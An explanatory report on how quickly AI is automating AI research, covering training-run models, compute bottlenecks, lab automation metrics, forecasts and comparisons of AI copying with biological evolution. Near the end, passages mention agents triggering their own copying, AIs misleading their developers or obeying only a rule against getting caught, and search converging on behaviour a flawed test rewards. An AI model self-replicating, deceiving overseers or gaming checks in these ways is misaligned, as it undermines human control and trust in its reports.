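Davidson's main comparison, 5 months versus 16, uses a value of three. His central estimate is about five, so the top row, where the process takes more than two years with retraining, is closer to what he considers likely.

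Retraining roughly triples the time here, rather than adding 20%, because the company has already spent 100 days on its first training run, and the new training is small by comparison at first. New training adds to the system's effective training, which is the computation needed to reach the same level with the original algorithms. Effective training reaches only 1.6 times its starting level after 60 days and 2.5 times after 100, but 13 times after 200, once the algorithms are much better. (These multiples are from the note's table. Its text gives higher ones for 100 and 200 days.) If the first run took 30 days, there is less earlier training to match, so retraining only about doubles the time.

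Which result is more realistic depends on how suddenly AI takes over research. If this happens gradually, developers have years to shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, and the 20% estimate is more realistic. If it happens suddenly, while runs still take three months, the simulation is more realistic. Runs have been getting longer so far, which supports the simulation. But the formula for the best run length suggests that runs would get shorter as progress sped up. At Davidson's assumed pace of about one software doubling a month, a 100-day run would be more than twice the best length.

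Several of Davidson's other assumptions could fail. The one most favourable to fast progress is that new training can build on the existing model. Some improvements, such as a new architecture, may not work with the existing weights, so the developer would have to train a new model from scratch. Davidson also assumes that developers can speed up training by spreading it over more chips where necessary, but some training steps depend on the results of earlier ones, which limits the speedup.

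Other assumptions make progress look too slow. Davidson leaves out better post-training, better harnesses and cheaper ways to run the same model, none of which needs a new main training run. Such gains made OpenAI's products much better between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its base models improved little. If these gains continued, the real time would fall between the columns with and without retraining. Davidson also holds the number of chips fixed, although the world's stock is growing quickly.

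He concludes that a software intelligence explosion would be unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still took about three months when the explosion began. A faster explosion becomes much more plausible if training runs take a month or less, or if large gains are possible without retraining.

### One pool of chips

A developer may have to divide its chips among serving customers, running copies of the current model as AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the successor. Suppose it moves a fifth of the chips from a 100-day training run to running more AI researchers. The training run then takes 125 days, so the move is worthwhile only if the extra researchers find improvements worth more than 25 days of delay.

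Anthropic shares one pool of computing power across all its work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of this went to serving paying customers, compared with at most 44% in the first half of 2025. An estimated $5.93 billion or more, about 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic said customers wanted more computing power than it had, so using more for research meant turning away business.

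The Decoder reports that OpenAI decided in March 2026 to shut down its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for Spud.

The main training run takes up less than half of a developer's R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate how much three companies spent on the runs that produced their released models, including post-training.

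| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models the companies never released. Applying these shares to Anthropic's 66% would put final training runs at roughly 6 to 15% of all its computing. Anthropic may well divide its spending differently, and the shares measure money rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a main run because more jobs fail and chips sit idle longer, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the cost.

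Still, based on these figures, shortening the main run would free relatively few chips. Copies working as researchers would compete for chips mainly with the experiments needed to test their own ideas. Safety research needs the same chips. The Indian Express reports that in one week in July, 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety.

### Whether chips or researchers set the pace

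Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that experiments are the main limit on how fast AI can improve. Ideas in machine learning often fail for reasons nobody predicted, so researchers have to test them, and every test needs chips. A company with a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips would produce ideas much faster than it could test them.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this objection with a standard formula from economics. Let L be the amount of research labour, K the computing power for research and Y the pace of software progress, each equal to 1 at the start. If labour and computing power have equal weight, then

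Y = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, each input is of limited use without the other, so adding labour alone eventually stops helping. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so with K fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). Forethought's graph uses ρ = −0.2 as an example, which gives a limit of 2^5, or 32 times the starting pace.

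| Value of ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32× | 1,000× | no limit |
| −0.2 | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.5 | 3.8× | 4.0× | 4× |

A small change in ρ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power, makes the difference between an intelligence explosion and a modest speed-up. Nobody knows its value for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate it with two models, which gave conflicting answers.

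Another estimate supports the sceptics even without a fixed ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that computing power contributes about two thirds of research progress and labour one third, which corresponds to ρ = 0. Adding AI researchers increases only labour, the smaller input, so the estimated return on research effort falls by about two thirds, to below one. A return of one means that doubling all the research done so far doubles software efficiency. Below one, each improvement helps too little to offset the greater difficulty of the next, so progress slows down.

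The main reply is that more efficient algorithms also make experiments need less computation. Even if the number of chips is fixed, each software doubling could let them run about twice as many experiments of a given kind. In the formula, K would then grow along with L, and the ceiling would rise. Forethought points to past efficiency gains as evidence that both experiments and training runs could keep getting faster. Better researchers could also learn more from each experiment by designing it more carefully or dropping unpromising ideas before testing them.

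This reply works only if researchers can learn from small experiments what will help a large model. Some improvements that help large models a lot do little for small ones. Finding them requires experiments that grow with the leading models, and these larger tests may use up the savings from better algorithms. Epoch AI considers this a suggestive argument for a computing bottleneck, but calls the evidence shaky and thinks automated researchers could plausibly get around it. It also notes that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software has been improving, and that correcting this makes an explosion look more likely.

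Spending patterns partly support the sceptics. Developers that use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs presumably think the experiments are worth it. But those budgets suit companies whose good researchers are scarce and expensive. A company with millions of cheap ones might plan each experiment far more carefully and need fewer experiments.

Pachocki thinks something like this could happen soon. He writes that OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve open problems in mathematics, one after another, and that a similar wave of advances in pre-training could conceivably come as early as 2027. He concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but points out that the field has repeatedly overlooked simple ideas for years. Such ideas were held up by a shortage of people to think of them, so more AI researchers would help even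 without more chips, though it is unknown how many of these ideas remain.

The Effective Altruism Forum post proposes directly measuring how much a lack of computing power slows research, by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing their progress. If teams with a tenth of the chips achieved nearly as much, the sceptics' case would be much weaker, at least for research at the scale tested.

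## How much of the work of building a successor AI already does

Anthropic's models write most of the company's code, and by October 2026 OpenAI's agents could finish without help nearly half of the shorter research tasks that staff gave them. Neither company has a model that can build its successor alone. AI has sped up individual tasks far more than overall progress, the pace of which had roughly doubled at Anthropic by October 2026.

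### From tool to sole developer

Epoch AI rates the automation of AI research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Near the bottom, AI is a tool, as when a programmer decides what to write, asks a chatbot for a few lines of code and pastes them in.

At AL3, AI does large parts of a research task under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it would identify a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. To design and train its successor alone, a model would have to do this for every part of the work.

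By August 2026, Claude was working at AL4 in 26% of Anthropic's research and development and at AL3 or above in more than 90%, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. It had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the AL4 share was below 1% in February. Anthropic derived these shares from Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The shares also don't show whether the AL4 work is the work that matters most for a new model.

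OpenAI's systems seem to be at a similar stage. In September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### Code and short tasks

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The true share is probably higher, because the attribution system misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include automatically generated files that no person typed.

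In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the code also goes into work nobody would have done by hand. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would hardly have put someone on that job for four years, so it did not gain four years of progress. METR (2026) separates speed from value in its survey of AI use, partly because people with AI tools take on jobs that were not worth doing before they became quick.

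Anthropic also gives every new model the same optimisation test. The model must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible, and the code must still pass fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

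The comparison between models is informative because the test stayed the same. The figure of 52 is less informative because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. It also doesn't mean Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a person, because a person would presumably find more savings with more time.

OpenAI measured a much wider range of work in its November 2026 follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the kind of task. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the figures for technical questions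 and for training and testing environments.

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. If researchers learned to give agents the jobs that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the models had not improved. It could fall if researchers trusted newer models with harder jobs. The success rate also includes tasks where people helped. In the September report, which covers the months up to July, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

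OpenAI's agents did better on longer tasks than their success rate on shorter ones would suggest. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each of two separate tasks would complete both about 21% of the time, but OpenAI's agents completed 35% of the tasks that were roughly twice as long. The longer tasks may have been of an easier kind, but there is no sign that success rates fall sharply beyond four hours.

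### Choosing what to try next

An AI that writes code and monitors training runs still needs someone to decide which experiments to run. In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI could make those decisions by giving a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own score and the score the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other, closed 97%.

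The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. If the two people each worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as long, so the result is better evidence of what many agents can do in parallel than of how skilled one agent is. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which limits how much it could contribute to a successor.

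Another Anthropic test looked at single decisions. In real research sessions from January to March 2026, staff found 129 moments when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

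Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the person chose badly. In a second set of 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the time when people chose badly and 20% when they chose well, people would have to choose badly in more than about two thirds of all decisions for the model to win more than half. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that the models are getting better at such choices, but it does not show that Claude already chooses better than Anthropic's researchers do.

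*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used experiments instead of a judge. Each of its eight tasks is a problem from AI development, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and with the same coding agent. At least two experts worked on each task, and the best human attempt became the standard for that task.

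Models are scored by how little computing they need. If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a certain result and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

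On these tasks, Opus 5.5 gets the expert's result from the same GPU in less than half the time, which bears on the argument that a shortage of chips for experiments would hold AI researchers back. But *TasteVal* measures only experiments run one after another on one chip, while developers run many at once on large clusters.

The quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing a model used, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved much more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their final results are.

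The models' results also depend on a clear score. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid how they would score the work, so the models had to devise their own tests. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the experts in the comparison still had the score to guide them, so the second figure understates the model's relative performance. But much real research has no reliable score, and the models had another weakness that would matter there. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that.

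### From faster tasks to faster successors

If AI makes some steps of a process faster, the whole process speeds up by less, because the other steps take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed five times.

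| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project if that share is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 17× | 20× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

Raising AI's share of the work from 80% to 95% speeds up the whole project more than making AI ten times faster again at the 80% it already does. The slow remainder includes both human work and a main training run of several months. Anthropic has already hit one such bottleneck, because Claude now produces code faster than the company's engineers can review it.

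The same reasoning applies to the eightfold rise in code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the total amount of code only up to a limit. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each improvement needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that AI has also sped up the other work, or that engineers now write much more code for each improvement. Both are probably true, and more code per improvement would make the amount of code a poor measure of progress.

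METR made the most thorough outside estimate of the overall effect after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive.

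Amdahl's law could account for the whole difference if AI made about half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. More likely, the 12 is also too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considers that figure very weak evidence because staff answered informal polls with little effort. The polls were also about the newest model in October, while the 1.9 covers a year in which staff mostly used weaker models. Some of the benefit may not show in the benchmarks yet.

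METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and it attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Its overall range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3, is wider than the statistical range. The real change could be smaller, because the index is skewed towards tasks with easily checked results and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but the removal leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

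An OpenAI survey of 101 of its research staff suggests an effect of similar size. It asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team produced the same output with 40% fewer people, each remaining person would be producing about 1.7 times as much. The question was hypothetical, but it did make staff weigh the agents against resources they value.

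OpenAI's benchmark scores show a smaller change. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the company's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for Epoch AI's index, which uses different benchmarks. OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff until June 2026, so most of the period covered by its index came before the heaviest use of agents.

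### What people still do, and for how long

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

People also still supply most of the main ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said a person came up with the main idea, but it only worked well after Codex suggested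 a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

Sceptics doubt that better performance on well-defined tasks will lead to good judgement about open-ended ones. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which a team based at Princeton gave leading agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them because of results from poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

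Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach. But some of the failures don't depend on a reviewer's taste. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and they ignored explicit instructions about how to divide their time.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests research judgement using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers agree with its answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The benchmark's answers are somewhat unreliable, because the researchers' initial ratings matched their colleagues' barely more often than chance. Agreement rose only after they had discussed the proposals and set aside ratings they were unsure about.

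Favaro and Clark argue that progress needs less judgement of this kind than people think. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this work well. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of AI research is software engineering. Favaro and Clark add that models may later acquire this judgement, as they learned to explain jokes. An OpenAI pre-training researcher quoted by iXBT still feels better than the models at telling which ideas deserve attention but has no confidence that this will last.

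*TasteVal* gives some support to both sides. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' official submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions contained one either, so this isn't clear evidence of a limit on AI. Good results on these problems evidently came from combining and adapting known methods. But the tasks came with a problem already chosen and a quick way to check the answer. A model can learn within hours whether an experiment helped, while it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Choosing directions therefore seems likely to take longer to automate.

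Progress could become much faster before full automation. In its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR criticised the report for overlooking this possibility. If choosing directions takes 5% of the work and AI does everything else, Amdahl's law allows a speed-up of up to 20 times.

### Forecasts

Favaro and Clark set no date for full recursive self-improvement, but they write that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. They think AI development will probably first reach a stage where AI does most of the work while people choose directions and judge results. If the current trend holds, they expect AI to complete software tasks during 2026 that would take a skilled person several days, and tasks in 2027 that would take several weeks.

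METR measures the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. This length has been doubling about every four months, and it was 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. At that rate, it would reach 96 hours, or more than two working weeks, by February 2027. Someone would still need to check the model's work on tasks that long, because it would fail half of them.

Some recent forecasts have proved too cautious. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That is below METR's central estimate and only just reaches the bottom of METR's range. Hyperdimensional predicted in February 2026 that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands, within a year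 or two. By August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform.

After METR's report in November, thezvi wrote that full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, but that unknown bottlenecks could prevent it. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. A doubled rate of progress is a fairly weak basis for predicting full automation, because the last few percent of the work could take much longer to automate than the rest.

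Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. Its median date for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that models improve as fast at frontier research as they do on small tasks with quick, reliable scores.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of having an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. By its own measurements, the company met the first deadline. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki describes the 2028 system as something like a research laboratory in a data centre that can work on complex problems independently while people stay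 in charge and set the goals. OpenAI also says its reports on research acceleration do not mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. It could therefore meet the March 2028 goal with a system that still relies on people to decide what its successor should be.

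## How AI copying and succession differ from biological reproduction

When a bacterium divides, it adds to the population and occasionally miscopies a gene, which supplies the variation that natural selection acts on. AI developers copy models and change them in separate processes. Starting another instance produces an exact copy, usually within minutes, while making a changed successor takes weeks or months. Some people who make evolutionary arguments about AI assume that changed models can appear as quickly as exact copies.

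### Feature by feature

| | Bacterium | Human | Another instance of a model | Successor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | About 20 minutes in ideal conditions | 25 to 30 years | About ten seconds to ten minutes on free hardware | About two months between releases, longer with a new main training run |
| Fidelity | Very high, with rare mutations | A new mix of two parents' genes, plus mutations | Exact | Different weights by design |
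| Maturity at birth | Can soon divide again | Needs many years of growth and learning | Has all the original's abilities at once | Has its abilities on release, because training comes first |
| Acquired knowledge | Genes carry very little of it | Parents teach it, but genes do not carry it | The copy has everything in the weights, and saved notes or conversations if someone copies those too | Some passes on through reused weights, data and code |
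| Source of variation | Copying errors and genes from other bacteria | Mixing of parents' genes and copying errors | None, unless someone alters the copy | Design choices, new data and training |
| Material cost | Nutrients for one cell | Food and years of care | GPU memory and electricity | A large cluster for weeks or months, plus experiments |
| Limits to growth | Food and space | Resources and how many children people have | Free GPUs and demand for the work | Chips, research and training time |

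Computers copy AI models far more accurately than human cells copy DNA. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith estimates that each division of a human cell adds about 1.8 point mutations (changes to single letters of DNA). He multiplies an error rate of 3 in 10 billion per letter by the cell's 6 billion letters. If computers miscopied bits at that rate, every copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 805-gigabyte checkpoint would contain about 1,900 wrong bits. Software can detect such errors with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, and fetch the damaged part again.

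Acquired knowledge passes on more easily in AI than in biological reproduction, but not automatically. Whatever an instance works out during a conversation is lost unless the instance or someone else saves it. The models in Zhou and Freeman's tests, for example, saved their debugging notes.

Bacteria have one clear advantage over AI models, which is that they build their daughter cells, including the machinery for the next division, from sugar and minerals. A model cannot build a GPU, so its copies depend on hardware made in factories.

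### Exact copies do not evolve

A bacterium that doubles every 20 minutes could have a billion descendants after ten hours. If one division in a thousand introduces a mutation, that population will have had about a million mutations, some of which may help it survive an antibiotic. A billion instances of an AI model loaded from one file would have no mutations and would share every weakness of the original.

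Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, describes the cells in a human body as partly "de-Darwinized". They still divide and mutate, but they all come from one fertilised egg, and any advantage one cell gains over its neighbours has little lasting effect unless it is in the line that produces eggs or sperm. Similarly, how well an instance of a commercial model does its work affects later models only if the developer uses the results in training or in deciding what to build.

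*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) suggests that several AI generations could pass within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations means one every 42 minutes, and a billion means one every 2.5 seconds. New instances of a model could be started every 42 minutes, but exact copies have no differences for natural selection to act on. If a new model came out every two months, there would be 480 generations in 80 years. The paper is about future systems that edit their own code, however, so today's release dates do not refute it. A system could already rewrite its prompts or harness every few minutes, though it could not retrain a large model that often.

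Deliberate change can partly make up for having fewer generations. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways for a population to adapt after its environment changes. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, and only one of them leads to offspring in any given generation. The first action succeeds with probability p. A lineage in which everyone chooses the same action dies out the first time that action fails, so the lineage grows fastest in the long run if a share p of its members choose the first action. If a share f choose it instead, the growth lost per generation is

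p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

Suppose the first action succeeds 80% of the time but only half of the lineage chooses it. The loss is 0.19, so in each generation the lineage typically grows to about 82% of the size it could have reached. If the share choosing the first action rises to 65%, halfway to the best value of 80%, the loss falls by almost three quarters.

Under Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they were born with, and better behaviours spread because those individuals have more offspring. This can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit the improvement. Under what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, each kind of evolution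 is faster than the one before. In the most favourable case, the gain from testing n variants grows roughly as 2 × ln n, so testing 100 variants instead of 10 doubles the gain.

The same search can lead to the wrong behaviour just as quickly if the test rewards it. More variants bring the population to that behaviour sooner, and its measured performance improves throughout. Natural selection may eventually correct the error, because it acts on real outcomes, but this can be slow. These results come from a very simple model and are measured in generations, so they do not show how many months this would take.

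### Scaffolded reproduction

Godfrey-Smith groups reproducing things partly by where the copying machinery is. A cell is a simple reproducer because it contains the machinery that makes the next cell. A human being is a collective reproducer, made up of many cells that also reproduce. Genes and viruses are scaffolded reproducers, which depend on machinery outside themselves. Cells copy genes, and an infected cell copies the virus's genetic material and builds its coat.

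A model copied by its developer's systems fits this last category fairly well. Storage networks, schedulers and inference engines do all the copying, while the weights determine what kind of model results. No physical part of the old instance needs to be in the new one, which would rule out reproduction on some accounts. The philosopher Jim Griesemer, for example, requires offspring to contain material from their parents and to go through development. Godfrey-Smith considers this too narrow because retroviruses such as HIV clearly evolve, even though the infected cell makes every part of the new virus.

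*Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?* argues that genomes scientists assemble in the laboratory belong to the same lineage as the natural genomes they imitate. Synthetic genomes may be the closest biological parallel to a copied AI model, since in both cases people choose what to copy and provide the machinery.

Identical copies can still be separate individuals. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued that all the dandelions descended asexually from one seed are parts of a single scattered plant. By the same reasoning, fifty instances of a chatbot would be one large object that had grown. Godfrey-Smith replies that under this rule most dividing bacteria would not be reproducing, even though bacteria clearly evolve by natural selection.

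The category fits less well when it comes to parents, because Godfrey-Smith expects a new individual to owe its existence mainly to particular earlier individuals. If a new instance copies its weights from the GPU memory of a running instance, as in FlashBoot, the running instance is a reasonable candidate for its parent. If fifty instances load the same file from disk, none of them is the parent of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* describes the biologist Richard Dawkins's distinction between replicators, which get copied, and vehicles, which replicators produce to deal with the environment. This distinction suits the case better. The weights would be the replicator and the instances its vehicles. The instances' useful work gives the developer a reason to run more of them.

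A virus also triggers its own copying, unlike a file on a server. The agents in Palisade's study are more like viruses because their own actions trigger the copying. The theoretical biologist Wasburne points out that useful tools, from obsidian blades to telephones, have always replicated through people, so depending on outside machinery is not in itself a sign of danger. Who controls the machinery matters more, and a developer can refuse to copy a model, whereas a cell usually cannot stop a virus from using it to replicate.

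Succession is harder to describe as reproduction than copying is. A new model may draw on an older model's weights, data that several other models generated, and ideas from competitors, so it has no clear set of parents. Succession also often replaces one model with only one other. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes reproduction from metamorphosis partly because a caterpillar can turn into only one butterfly. Retiring each model when the next arrives is closer to metamorphosis, whereas developing several specialised models from the same base multiplies lineages.

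### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection could become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means that they spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

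He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin to argue that selection would apply to AI. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept these as minimum conditions, but object that evolution can meet them to very different degrees and that conclusions drawn from wild animals may not hold where people direct most of the process.

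Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary widely, because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different jobs, and because groups of varied systems often make better decisions than a single system. Boudry and Friederich reply that he leaves the source of the variation unclear. In the standard biological case, mutations are small and random, whereas engineers make large changes and have some idea of their effects. Engineered variation can still meet Lewontin's condition, which does not require variation to be random, but the argument that selection will produce selfish AI is weaker, because people who choose the changes can try to keep selfish traits out.

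Hendrycks argues that AI systems can inherit traits without reproducing, as long as each generation copies, learns from or imitates an earlier one. Even a model trained from scratch usually reuses successful architectures and data. Boudry and Friederich object that developers share improvements freely between lineages, which mixes their lines of descent and leaves selection less to act on. Bacteria are a good counterexample to the stronger form of this objection, because they pick up genes from unrelated bacteria and antibiotic resistance spreads faster as a result. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a model might do something similar by finding and adding code that helps it replicate.

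Sharing weakens the case for selfishness in one way. If competitors can adopt a useful trait without copying the rest of the system, the trait can spread even if its original lineage doesn't. For example, every company might adopt an efficient training method, including the company whose older models it helped replace.

The third condition, differential success, is the most disputed. Hendrycks points out that some AI systems will certainly attract more users and imitators than others, as web browsers did. Boudry and Friederich agree, but compare this to animal breeding. Selection among dogs was severe, and it often favoured friendliness and obedience because people chose which dogs bred. Developers and customers likewise decide which models to copy, and most want helpful, obedient systems. Even ruthless competition between companies could therefore favour docile AI.

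However, breeders can select only for what they notice. Hendrycks observes that appearing useful can help a product spread as much as being useful. He also expects competition to push companies to check less and delegate more. In his example, a firm relaxes the instruction "don't break the law" to a rule against getting caught. An agent under the weaker rule has more options and may earn more, so the firm has a reason to run more copies of it. Dogs also could never mislead their breeders about their behaviour in any sophisticated way or take over the breeding.

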